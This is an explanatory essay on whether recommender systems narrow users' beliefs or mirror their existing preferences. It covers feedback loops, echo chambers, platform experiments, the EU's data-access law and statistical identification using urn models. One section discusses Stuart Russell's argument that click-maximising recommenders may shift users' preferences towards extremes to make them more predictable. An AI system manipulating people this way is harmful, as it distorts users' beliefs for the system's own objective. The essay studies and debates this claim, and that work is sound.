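# Do recommender systems narrow belief or reflect what people already prefer? Feedback loops, viewpoint diffusion and how to tell them apart

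## What recommenders do and what the rival explanations claim

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what that user will click, watch or like. Recommenders fill the feeds of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and X, and arrange the films on Netflix and the products on Amazon. Their predictions are based on people's past choices, and the results determine what people can most easily choose next. This feedback loop makes a narrow feed hard to interpret. Someone who sees little besides one topic, or one side of an argument, may have wanted it all along, or the software may have narrowed what they see and, in time, what they like or believe. Eli Pariser gave this second possibility its best-known name, the "filter bubble", in 2011. Some researchers have since found signs that recommenders instead bring people views they would not have looked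 for.

### The cycle, followed through two turns

A recommender repeats four steps. It predicts how a user would respond to each available item, shows the items with the best predictions, records what the user does, and retrains on the record. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, set out a widely used way to make the prediction. The system keeps one list of numbers for the user, $p_u$, and one for each item, $q_i$. It scores the match by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the products:

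$$s(u,i) = p_u^{\top} q_i$$

Systems of this type typically use 20 to 100 numbers per list, and current ones add large neural networks, but two numbers are enough to show how the cycle works.

Ruth, a hypothetical user, opens a video app that shows two videos at a time. After a few earlier visits, the app's model scores her interest in cooking at 0.6 and in politics at 0.5. The app has four new videos to choose from.

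| Kind of video | Its numbers (cooking, politics) | Score, first turn | Score, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Report on food prices | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| Tour of a chef's kitchen | 0.85, 0 | 0.51 | 0.595 |
| Election debate | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In the first turn, the lesson and the report score highest, so Ruth sees those two. She watches the lesson to the end and swipes past the report. The app logs both actions, and the next round of training adjusts her numbers to fit them, to say 0.7 for cooking and 0.45 for politics. When four new videos of the same kinds arrive, the kitchen tour now scores higher than the report, so both videos she sees are about cooking.

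Ruth's tastes never changed. She might well have enjoyed the debate, but the app never offered it, and in the log a video she would have skipped looks the same as one she never saw. De Pasquale and colleagues call this exposure bias. The second turn makes it worse because it adds data about cooking and none about politics. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) gave an early account of the general problem, which is that each new model trains on behaviour that the previous system's recommendations helped shape.

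Commercial systems are more elaborate, as the code X has published shows. In the version that X (2026) released in May, a model uses a person's engagement history to estimate the probability of a like, a reply, a repost and a dozen other actions on each post. The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like in the version X released in 2023. A one-percentage-point increase in the predicted probability of a reply therefore raised a post's score as much as a 27-point increase in the predicted probability of a like. In the weights X published in August 2026, the weight for a reply is 5.0.

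Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts about the user, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. So even a feed that faithfully follows a user's behaviour follows only the reactions the company has chosen to count.

Retraining can also be fast. *Monolith* (2022) describes a recommender from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that trains on user actions as they stream in and updates the live service's parameters every few minutes, so Ruth's two turns could fit into one evening.

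### Three explanations and the causes they propose

Suppose that a month later Ruth's screen is still all cooking. One explanation is preference sorting, in which people with different existing tastes or views choose different content and the recommender passes those differences through. On this account, Ruth likes cooking more than politics, and her feed reflects that. In the model from *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), a recommender amplifies a topic for a user only when the topic's share of what the user consumes exceeds its share of what the user values. If the two shares match, the recommender is only sorting. If left-wing videos account for 25% of the value a person would get from the catalogue but 50% of what the person watches, the recommender has amplified them.

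The best-known evidence for sorting comes from YouTube. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had automated accounts replay the viewing histories of real Americans, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Some accounts then continued along the person's actual viewing path, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, and the gap was widest for those based on the heaviest partisan viewers. People can also choose one-sided news at the level of whole outlets. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* used browsing data from Europe and the US and found that a single ideological camp generally supplied more than 75% of the average participant's political news online, though this figure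 doesn't show how people came across that news.

A runaway loop is a different kind of cause, in which recommendations affect choices, choices become data, and a small initial difference grows at each turn instead of fading or settling. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) treats a user's interest as a quantity that repeated exposure can push up or down, and works out when it will run to an extreme. Suppose Ruth's neighbour starts at 0.5 for cooking and 0.6 for politics, close to Ruth's own numbers. If a runaway loop is at work, a year later one of them sees only recipes and the other only campaign clips, and their original tastes are too similar to explain the difference. The paper supports this with theory and simulated users, which show that the process is possible but not how often it happens on real platforms.

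Viewpoint diffusion claims that recommenders broaden exposure by showing people views they would not have met through their own choices. X's 2023 algorithm was able to do this, as about half of the roughly 1,500 candidate posts for each feed came from accounts the user did not follow, according to Li and Gao. *How social network sites and other online intermediaries increase exposure to news* (Scharkow, 2020) found strong evidence in web-tracking data that such intermediaries foster more varied news diets.

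Diffusion can also explain a divided audience, because contact between people can divide them. *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) presents a model in which people who interact only locally disagree along many different lines, so neighbours who vote differently might still support the same football team. Once digital media connect people beyond their locality, these disagreements align with party, as do more and more tastes and identities. (The "sorting" in that title means this alignment, not preference sorting.) Field experiments on contact have had mixed results. According to *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, exposure to opposing views on Twitter increased polarization, while two months of opposing news on Facebook reduced affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards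 their own political side and towards the other.

Each of the three causes implies a different change in what Ruth would watch if the app gave her a plain chronological list instead. If her feed reflects sorting, she would keep picking out the cooking videos. If a runaway loop narrowed it, her viewing would broaden again, unless her tastes have changed in the meantime. If the recommender was bringing her things she would never have looked for, her viewing would narrow further. All three could be true on one platform, for different people or subjects, so an average over users may describe none of them well.

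### Bubbles, echo chambers and who builds them

Much of the public argument uses the word "bubble", which doesn't identify a cause. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020) distinguishes two structures that popular discussion treats as one. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, while members of an echo chamber may hear outside voices but have come to distrust them.

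Nguyen's example of a bubble involves no bad faith and hardly any technology. Someone's social network consists entirely of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person learns all about opera and contemporary art from them, but misses developments in rap, or a slide into fascism at home. Bubbles also inflate confidence. A person who picks advisers because they favour the Paleo diet, and then takes their agreement as evidence for the diet, has guaranteed that agreement in advance.

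An echo chamber takes more to create. Under Nguyen's definition, members must trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, because the community discredits outsiders and inflates the standing of insiders. To belong, people must also accept core beliefs that support this gap in trust. In every plausible real case Nguyen has come across, leaders also predict that outsiders will contradict them, so they gain credibility when outsiders do.

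Exposure to the missing sources can pop a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. Data showing that liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites count against bubbles but are not evidence for or against echo chambers. Nguyen's case is mostly conceptual, and its main empirical support is a 2008 study of conservative talk radio, so it does not establish how many online communities meet the stricter definition. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* uses "echo chamber" differently, to mean that repeated exposure reinforces an interest, which need not involve any distrust.

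Nguyen traces bubbles both to people's own search for like-minded sources and to outside filtering, including personalised algorithms. Pariser's filter bubble is the kind produced by technology. A bubble is therefore an outcome, and sorting, including people's sorting of themselves, is a cause. If a study finds that users chose their own narrow range of sources, it has shown who caused the narrowing, but those users may still be in a bubble. A narrow range is not always a bubble, however. Nguyen's definition requires "inadequate coverage", and a cook whose feed has nothing about carpentry isn't missing anything that matters. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* points out that this wording makes the term sound pejorative.

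It helps to cross the cause with the thing that narrows. The examples are invented.

| | Taste narrows | Belief narrows |
|---|---|---|
| **The user causes it** | A keen cook unfollows every channel except the cooking ones. | A parent who already doubts vaccines joins groups of like-minded parents and stops reading anything else. |
| **The recommender causes it** | After a few finished recipes the app stops offering travel films, and the viewer's old interest in them fades. | A parent with no view on vaccines looks up infant fevers, the app follows with stories of vaccine injury, and the parent comes to believe them. |

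In the bottom right-hand cell, the recommender has spread a viewpoint to someone who never sought it, and this has narrowed the person's beliefs, so diffusion and narrowing can happen together. Nguyen's distinction affects what would help this parent. If paediatricians are missing from the feed, adding them may be enough. But Nguyen reports seeing echo chambers form around anti-vaccination, and a parent who has learned there to distrust doctors may take a doctor's video as confirmation.

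### Runaway loops and lock-in

People who worry about feedback loops tend to treat two risks as one. The first is runaway, in which the loop keeps amplifying a change. The second is lock-in, in which a change in exposure, choice or belief remains after the recommender that caused it is gone. Either can occur without the other. If the difference between two people's feeds grows from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, then vanishes within a week of a switch to chronological order, the loop ran away without causing lock-in. An example of lock-in without runaway would be a difference that jumps from 0 to 1 on the first day, never grows, and is still there years after both people have left the platform.

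Real platforms offer partial examples of each. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave bots a history of far-right videos on YouTube and then switched them to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 moderate videos, whether the history was 30 or 120 videos long. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after the longer history. Exposure can therefore reverse quickly once viewing changes, but bots hold no beliefs, and a person might never switch.

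The strongest case for a lasting shift comes from an experiment on the platform X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks between July and September 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of policy and current-affairs views than those who kept the chronological one (a standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ). Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

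The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activist accounts, and people kept following them after switching it off. Posts from followed accounts still appear in a chronological feed, so a single click could sustain the change without any growth from one round of recommendations to the next. This inference has a gap, because the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others, but never on and then off for the same person.

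### From labels to a loop with three links

*From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) argues that empirical work should drop these labels because they make studies impossible to compare. Pariser defined a filter bubble as "a unique universe of information for each of us", while a later definition requires a user's recommendations to lose diversity over time. A feed could meet one definition and not the other. Measures vary too. One study computes the share of news visits that go to the other side's sites and another averages the slant of the videos YouTube recommends, so two such studies can reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about any facts.

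They propose replacing the labels with three variables: what users engage with, what the platform shows, and what users think. Researchers would then measure how engagement changes what the platform shows, how that changes what users think, and how users' thinking changes their engagement. Most of the literature doesn't meet this standard. A study that finds a narrow feed has measured only what the platform shows, and there is little reason to worry about a narrow feed if it doesn't affect what users think.

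The scheme also limits how much can be blamed on the software, since the algorithm governs only the step from what people engage with to what they are shown, while psychology and social life govern the other two. A loop may stop because viewing hours are finite, because friends and family also have influence, or because platforms build in limits. X, for instance, lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author.

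Stray and colleagues judged in 2023 that each of the three effects probably exists in some form, often small and dependent on context, but they knew of no study that had measured all three consistently on real users. They sketch such a study, which would test whether a video site pushes people towards violent extremism. Researchers would rate how extreme each video is, record whether users watch at least two minutes of it, and survey users' sympathy for violent radicalization. In experiments lasting perhaps six months, they would add artificial engagement with extreme videos to see whether recommendations change in response, then change the videos on offer to see whether attitudes change, then track whether the changed attitudes alter what people watch. Stray and colleagues suggest that, for ethical reasons, the altered feeds should perhaps only be milder than usual.

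Positive results on all three would not demonstrate a runaway loop, because three real but weak effects can multiply into a small one that fades after a cycle or two. The survey would have to cover whom people trust as well as what they believe, or it would miss an echo chamber.

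## Why the question arose only recently

The study that Stray and colleagues sketch is possible only if software learns from each person's behaviour and researchers can see what it shows people. The big social platforms adopted such software mostly during the 2010s. Outside researchers still rarely get to see its output.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

People worried about one-sided reading before machine-learning systems chose what they read. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab popularised the "Daily Me", a newspaper tailored to a single reader. Students at the lab built an early version called Fishwrap. By 1996 critics were using the word "cyberbalkanization" for the splitting of the internet into like-minded groups. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who can screen out whatever they don't care for will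 miss the chance encounters and shared experiences that a democracy needs.

In these accounts the reader does the filtering. If Ruth ticks "cooking" on a form and leaves "politics" blank, her newspaper is narrow because she chose its topics, and it stays narrow until she changes the form. This may be bad for her or for the country, but we can tell that her choice caused it without running an experiment.

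Steven Johnson came closer to the modern worry in *Emergence*, also from 2001. He argued that a newspaper fitted to a person's tastes on one day would create too much positive feedback, so that day's choices would affect what the person saw for the rest of their life.

Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) focused on systems that learn from their users. It describes how a company works out who people are and what they like, gives them content to match, and then keeps adjusting the match. The company learns from behaviour, such as the links people click and the films they queue, so users don't have to fill in a form. One engineer told Pariser that Google tailored search results using 57 pieces of data, including the user's location and type of computer.

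It is then no longer obvious who caused the narrowing, and Ruth may not know that anything is missing. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues studied 40 Facebook users for a 2015 paper and found that more than 60% did not know the site filtered their feed.

Pariser's own evidence was thin. During the 2011 revolution in Egypt, two friends searched Google for "Egypt", and one got prominent links about the revolution on the first page of results while the other got none. The journalist Jacob Weisberg then tried several political searches with five associates of differing views and saw only minor differences. Both tests were tiny, and they compared people with each other rather than with what the same person would have seen without personalisation.

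### When feeds began to learn

Recommenders that learn from behaviour are older than the debate over whether they narrow belief. Amazon was using customers' purchases to suggest products by 1998. In the 2010s, similar methods became the main way of selecting content on the platforms where many people get their news and opinions.

Facebook opened its News Feed in 2006. In 2010 its engineers explained in public how they ranked it, with a formula called EdgeRank:

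$$\text{score} = \sum_e u_e \, w_e \, d_e$$

Here $e$ runs over the interactions attached to a story, such as comments and likes. For each interaction, $u_e$ is the closeness between the viewer and the person who interacted, $w_e$ is a weight for that kind of interaction, and $d_e$ shrinks as the interaction ages. An engineer could explain why a story ranked high from those three numbers. By August 2013, Facebook was describing a machine-learning system with around 100,000 factors, too many for anyone to explain a ranking by hand.

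YouTube changed its recommendations in 2012 to favour videos that people keep watching over videos they only click. In 2016 its engineers described a recommendation system that used deep neural networks trained on viewing histories. Twitter announced in February 2016 that it would put the tweets a user was most likely to care about at the top of the timeline, and soon made this the default. TikTok reached a mass audience in the United States after August 2018, when ByteDance merged Musical.ly into it.

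So Pariser was writing before most of this had happened, and tests of Google searches in 2011 are weak evidence about TikTok. The newer feeds also draw on a larger pool of posts. A feed of friends' posts can only reorder what friends have posted, but TikTok's main feed doesn't require users to have friends or follow accounts. It can therefore show people a narrower range of material than their friends would post, or a much wider one.

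### Russell's claim and a request for evidence

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a reason to expect these systems to change people even if nobody intends it. Russell argues that the solution for an algorithm trained to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to find items the user already likes, because it can then pick items the user is likely to click. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this sense, so the algorithm can increase clicks by moving users towards the extremes. The consequences Russell lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

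Russell's claim is stronger than the previous section's claim about a runaway loop. That loop could move Ruth towards cooking as easily as politics, whereas Russell's mechanism moves users towards whichever tastes are easiest to predict.

In April 2021, zdgroff (2021) posted the question *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences, but thought that changing people is hard, and that any gain from making them more predictable would probably be too small to detect or trivial compared with the gain from showing them what they would click on today. zdgroff also distinguished predictable clicks from changed preferences, since someone who discovers a new channel may reliably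 click on its next ten videos without any change in underlying tastes.

The forum user reallyeli offered a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks serves it to them. The content may still radicalise them and start a self-reinforcing cycle, but the explanation does not require that changing people leads to more clicks. zdgroff also favoured this explanation and could not see why Russell had rejected it.

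An example with invented numbers helps show where the two accounts differ. An app can recommend video A, which 10% of people click, or video B, which 8% click. People who click on B go on to click on 15% of later recommendations instead of 10%. A system that counts only the next click will always choose A. If it counts later clicks too, B loses 0.02 clicks at the start and gains 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004 on each later recommendation, so it makes up the loss after five. If B instead raises later clicking by a tenth of a percentage point, making up the loss takes 250 recommendations, and the system has to detect a tiny effect among everything else that changes what people click.

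Russell's mechanism therefore requires a training method that credits a recommendation with later clicks, and an effect on people large enough to learn from. One reply pointed out that Facebook had experimented with adjusting its notifications using deep reinforcement learning, which can account for later consequences, but it was unclear whether a method that ignored those consequences would have worked just as well. As for the effect on people, nobody in the thread provided a measurement showing that users had become more predictable.

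Users in the thread also got stuck on whether an algorithm can radicalise anyone "intentionally". Another user, SamClarke, thought this was beside the point, since training keeps whichever model scores best. In reply, reallyeli asked whether training would still have selected a model that serves extreme content if such content did not make people more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks straight away.

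Russell later co-authored a paper making a more limited version of the claim. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) attributes the direct incentive to shift preferences to systems trained over a long horizon. Some people in AI safety still doubted the wider worry. Rohin Shah read articles arguing that recommenders are addictive or create filter bubbles, and found them unconvincing. He noted, however, that people who had studied the subject in depth did see problems, though not the ones most people imagine.

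The original questioner proposed an experiment in which one group would use a recommender and another would not. Researchers would then put both groups in the same environment and see whether the first had become more predictable. A null result would be interesting only if the experiment used one of the algorithms Russell had in mind, with as much data as such an algorithm normally has, and only the platforms had both.

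### Lock-in on the scale of a culture

Formation Research, a group concerned with lock-in risks, has since extended the worry from individual users to whole societies. Its essay *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In* defines lock-in as a feature of the world, typically a negative element of human culture, staying stable for a long time. A totalitarian regime and the QWERTY keyboard would both count. This definition is broader than one that requires a change to outlast the recommender that caused it, because it also covers features that a running recommender might be holding in place.

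The group is most concerned about ideologies that survive by disabling criticism. In its example, Alice mildly prefers blue to green when she joins a social network. Her feed fills with blue posts, including more persuasive and extreme ones. Her preference may harden, and as green posts disappear she may forget the details of what green was like. An ideology that discourages criticism would do well in such a feed, because its followers would rarely see any.

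Every step is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how often people go through all of them. Formation Research acknowledges that the evidence on polarisation is inconclusive, cites a study that found amplification of extreme content on YouTube but not on Reddit or Gab, and leaves open whether recommenders add to polarisation or merely make it visible. It then argues that recommenders are an effective place to intervene whether or not they caused the problem. That would be true only if changing what a feed shows can change what people believe, which is one of the steps still in doubt.

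The essay also suggests that companies may have fixed the worst problems before researchers looked for them, since most of the studies came after the public had become concerned. YouTube, for instance, changed its recommender in 2019. A reassuring result from 2020 would then be weak evidence about the 2016 algorithm, which nobody outside the company can go back and test.

### What outsiders could not see

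To tell sorting from a loop, a researcher needs to know what the app showed Ruth and what it held back, as well as what she clicked. For most of the 2010s, outside researchers had little data beyond the clicks. Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao, for example, studied the browsing histories of 1.2 million American users of a Microsoft browser toolbar, recorded between March and May 2013. They could tell whether someone reached a news story directly, through a search engine or through social media, but not which stories that person had scrolled past.

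The platforms had much better data. In 2015 three Facebook researchers, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, compared the news that people's friends had shared with what the feed displayed and what people then opened. Twitter's data were better still, because when it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen 1% of users on the old one. That group provides very nearly the counterfactual needed to study this question. Twitter's researchers released a study of the ranked timeline's political effects in 2021.

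Outside academics got their first large opportunity to experiment on a platform's feeds during the 2020 US election, when Facebook, now Meta, let a team of them design experiments with its staff. The experiments changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. The first papers, published in July 2023, reported that large changes in what people saw over three months had changed their political attitudes very little. The academics had the final say over the text, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission". Nothing obliged Meta or any other company to allow another such study.

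Browser extensions let researchers collect data without a platform's permission. A volunteer installs a small program that records the posts or videos a site delivers. Platforms can still object, as Facebook did in August 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected political advertisements. Later extensions could also change what people saw. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used one to reorder posts on X inside the participants' own browsers, so they could run an experiment on a live feed without X's cooperation. But the method depends on people who are willing to install an extension, and it usually misses what they do in phone apps. It also records only the posts that reached the screen, not the candidates that the ranking system rejected.

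While these methods were improving, researchers were losing older sources of data. Twitter ended free academic access to its API, the interface through which programs request data, in 2023, and Meta shut down its widely used monitoring tool CrowdTangle the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A report for a British taskforce, with Boutopoulou as lead author, still found significant barriers to data access in September 2026 (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The code that X has published doesn't show which posts any particular person saw, so it doesn't replace the lost data.

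### Europe's legal route to the data

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 gave researchers a legal right to data that platforms had previously shared at their own discretion, at least for research on "systemic risks" from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Those risks include harm to civic discourse and elections (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A study of political belief should therefore qualify more easily than a study of why a user sees so much cooking content.

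Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. Under paragraph 12, they apply directly to a platform for data that are already public. Under paragraph 4, they ask a national regulator to approve a request for internal data. Ohme and Seiling list recommendation metrics among the internal data researchers can request, along with the exposure logs that outsiders have always lacked.

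Public access to platform data works only partly. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe how they tested it during the 2024 US presidential and 2025 German federal elections. They used automated accounts to record every post that Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed delivered, then requested the same posts through the platforms' official research tools. Instagram's tool excludes accounts below a follower threshold, and this rule alone removed 49.35% of the posts. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was roughly double for political content.

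These gaps make it harder to tell the rival explanations apart. Small accounts may be the ones people would never have found on their own, so a study that relied on Instagram's tool could understate how far the recommender spreads new viewpoints. The tools also remove most of the labels that record when a platform has moderated a post or lowered its ranking. Without those labels, researchers can't easily tell whether a post got little attention because people didn't want it or because the platform showed it to very few of them.

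Enforcement has begun, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access. In July 2026 it accepted a plan under which X will provide public data for free and its terms will no longer prohibit eligible researchers from collecting such data themselves. X has six months to carry this out. As Bekavac and Palmieri point out, the plan does not define the "appropriate volumes of data" X must provide, so X could comply and still supply a dataset with the same gaps.

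The route to internal data opened in late October 2025 and has been slower. One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal went live. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator, which handles TikTok, replied that the application had failed five of seven requirements, including proof of independence from commercial interests and of adequate data security (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026). By 19 May regulators had received 49 applications (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS, reported in Bruns’s *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

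Even an approved application would cover only one platform, so comparing YouTube with TikTok would take two applications. Applicants also have to guess what data a company holds, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are so far superficial. Bruns reports that researchers had asked for results from A/B tests, in which a platform tries a change on some users and compares them with others. Those results could be more useful than any log of ordinary use, because they show what similar people did under different rankings at the same time.

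Another duty in the Act may be more useful for a new experiment. Very large platforms must offer at least one recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to use it or to keep the personalised feed, much as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's chronological setting, without waiting for a regulator to release internal data.

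## Why click histories alone cannot settle it

A complete record of every user's clicks on a platform would almost certainly show that people who had clicked on left-leaning items were more likely to click on them again. Preference sorting would produce this pattern because people with left-leaning tastes keep choosing what they like, but so would a feedback loop in which each click leads to more clicks of the same kind. Some feedback loops produce exactly the same click patterns as sorting, so no amount of click data can distinguish them.

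### State dependence and fixed taste

Economists ran into this problem when they studied unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to become unemployed again, and James Heckman distinguished two explanations in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981). Under state dependence, being unemployed changes a person's preferences, the prices they face or the options open to them, so they later behave differently from an otherwise identical person who kept their job. Under what Heckman called "spurious state dependence", people differ from the start in lasting ways that the researcher can't measure, and one spell of unemployment predicts another only because the people who lose their jobs were already more prone to unemployment. Among a recommender's users, the lasting difference would be a fixed taste.

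If clicks change people, a month with a different feed could alter what they choose for long afterwards, whereas if clicks only reveal fixed tastes, people will go back to their old choices as soon as the old feed returns. Economists have disagreed about unemployment in a similar way. Edmund Phelps argued in 1972 that policies which reduce unemployment for a short time also reduce it in the long run, because people who stay in work don't lose valuable experience. Other economists assumed that unemployment has no lasting effect on people, so a short-term policy would have no long-term effect.

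Heckman's own data show how misleading a history can be. He followed 198 married American women who were aged 45 to 59 in 1968. Of the 86 who worked in both 1968 and 1969, 78 also worked in 1970, compared with only 5 of the 92 who worked in neither year. Heckman found that estimates which controlled poorly for lasting differences between the women greatly overstated the effect of past employment on later employment. With better controls, he still found some effect in this group, but only a weak one among women aged 30 to 44.

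### True and apparent contagion

Statisticians had faced the same problem decades earlier with accident data. They used the term "true contagion" for cases where one event makes another more likely, and "apparent contagion" for cases where events cluster only because some people run higher risks than others.

Neyman (1979), in *Some Memorable Incidents in Probabilistic/Statistical Studies*, recalled an example of this among London bus drivers. One theory held that each driver had a constant accident rate, and that the rates differed between drivers. If the rates follow a bell-like curve called a gamma distribution, the number of accidents per driver in a year should follow a negative binomial distribution. More drivers would then have no accidents, and more would have many, than if everyone ran the same risk. The London data fitted this pattern well, which seemed to confirm the theory.

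Neyman and his colleague Grace Bates then worked out what the opposite theory predicted. In that theory, all drivers start out equal, each accident changes the chance of another, and experience may gradually make drivers safer. It also predicted a negative binomial, which gave them a "little shock". *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (Coly, Yao and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 1920 Major Greenwood and Udny Yule had derived the distribution from differences between people, and that in 1923 Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya had derived it from contagion.

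A bus company would want to know which theory was right. If some drivers are more accident-prone than others, it could move them to other jobs. If one accident makes another more likely, it would do better to help any driver who has just had a first one.

Bates and Neyman's solution was to count each driver's accidents in the following year as well. This is often enough to tell the two explanations apart, but not always. The encyclopedia entry *Pólya-Lundberg Process* describes a process that can arise either from fixed rates that differ between people or as a limiting case of contagion. If accidents followed that process, we could not tell which explanation was right however many years we counted. Heckman noted the same exception for a simple game with coloured balls, which we can adapt to a feed and work through by hand.

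### Two populations with identical histories

In population A, each user has a fixed chance $p$ of choosing a left-leaning item over a right-leaning one. The values of $p$ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so there are as many users near 10% as near 50% or 90%. A user's choices don't change $p$, so this population represents pure preference sorting.

Population B has pure state dependence, meaning that everyone starts out the same and each choice changes the odds of the next. Each user starts with an urn that contains one left ball and one right ball. To make a choice, the user draws a ball at random, takes an item of that kind, and puts the ball back along with another of the same kind. If the first choice is left, the urn then holds two left balls and one right ball, so the next choice is left with probability 2/3.

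Now compare the chance that a user picks left twice in a row, and then three times. In A, we average over all the values of $p$:

$$\int_0^1 p^2\,dp = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \int_0^1 p^3\,dp = \frac{1}{4}$$

In B, we multiply the chances of successive draws:

$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Mixed histories match as well. The chance of left, right, left is 1/12 in both populations. In general, any particular history with $k$ left choices and $m$ right choices has the same chance in A and in B, whatever order the choices come in:

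$$\frac{k!\,m!}{(k+m+1)!}$$

This happens because, in B, the chance of a history depends only on how many choices of each kind it contains, not on their order. De Finetti's theorem states that any endless series of two-way choices with this property is indistinguishable from the choices of a person drawn at random from a population of people with fixed chances. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, the matching population has $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Other starting urns match other spreads of $p$, all of them Beta distributions.

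After thousands of choices, about a tenth of the users in each population will be choosing left more than 90% of the time. In A, those users were always like that. In B, they started out no different from anyone else, and the luck of their first few draws made them so. (B isn't a runaway loop, because each user's share of left choices settles down as the urn fills and a single ball matters less.)

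The same problem affects any recommender that learns from these histories. For a user with $k$ left choices and $m$ right ones, the best estimate of the probability that the next choice will be left is $(k+1)/(k+m+2)$ in both populations. Even if a system predicted people's choices as accurately as possible, its success would not show that their tastes existed before the platform did.

### When the order of choices helps

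The exact match between A and B depends on each choice adding one ball of its own kind. Suppose instead that left choices add a left ball and right choices add nothing. A user then picks left followed by right with chance 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, but right followed by left with chance 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With fixed tastes, both histories have chance $p(1-p)$, so they are equally common. A researcher who found that right-then-left was more common could rule out population A from the log alone.

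Finding that one order of clicks is more common than the reverse would not establish state dependence, because tastes can also drift for reasons unrelated to past choices. If a campaign makes everyone more interested in left-leaning items for a few weeks, right-then-left will become more common than left-then-right, even though no click has changed anyone's tastes. Drift can also produce streaks. Someone who follows an election closely in October and loses interest in November will have a run of political clicks that looks as if each one led to the next.

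Heckman included this case among his urns, as an urn whose contents change at random between draws, regardless of what the person draws. He warned that his simplest test for state dependence assumes this doesn't happen. In his data, unmeasured influences that faded over time fitted the women's work histories better than permanent differences did. To separate drift from state dependence, he had to assume a particular statistical form for those influences. He also had to estimate what had happened before his survey began, since a person's first recorded choice may already reflect earlier ones. A platform's log also lacks this earlier history, because it starts on the day the user joins.

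### What a random assignment adds

A researcher can't tell from click logs alone whether a recommender narrows users' beliefs or reflects what they already prefer, but can find out by randomizing each user's first item. Half the users get a left-leaning item and half get a right-leaning one, and then everyone chooses freely.

In A, the assigned item gives no information about the user's taste and does not change it, so the user next chooses left with probability 1/2, the average value of $p$. In B, an assigned left item adds a left ball, so that probability is 2/3.

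| | Population A (fixed tastes) | Population B (growing urns) |
|---|---|---|
| Left twice in a row | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Left three times in a row | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Left, right, left | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Left after the user *chooses* a left item | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Left after the researcher *assigns* a left item | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Left after the researcher assigns a right item | 1/2 | 1/3 |

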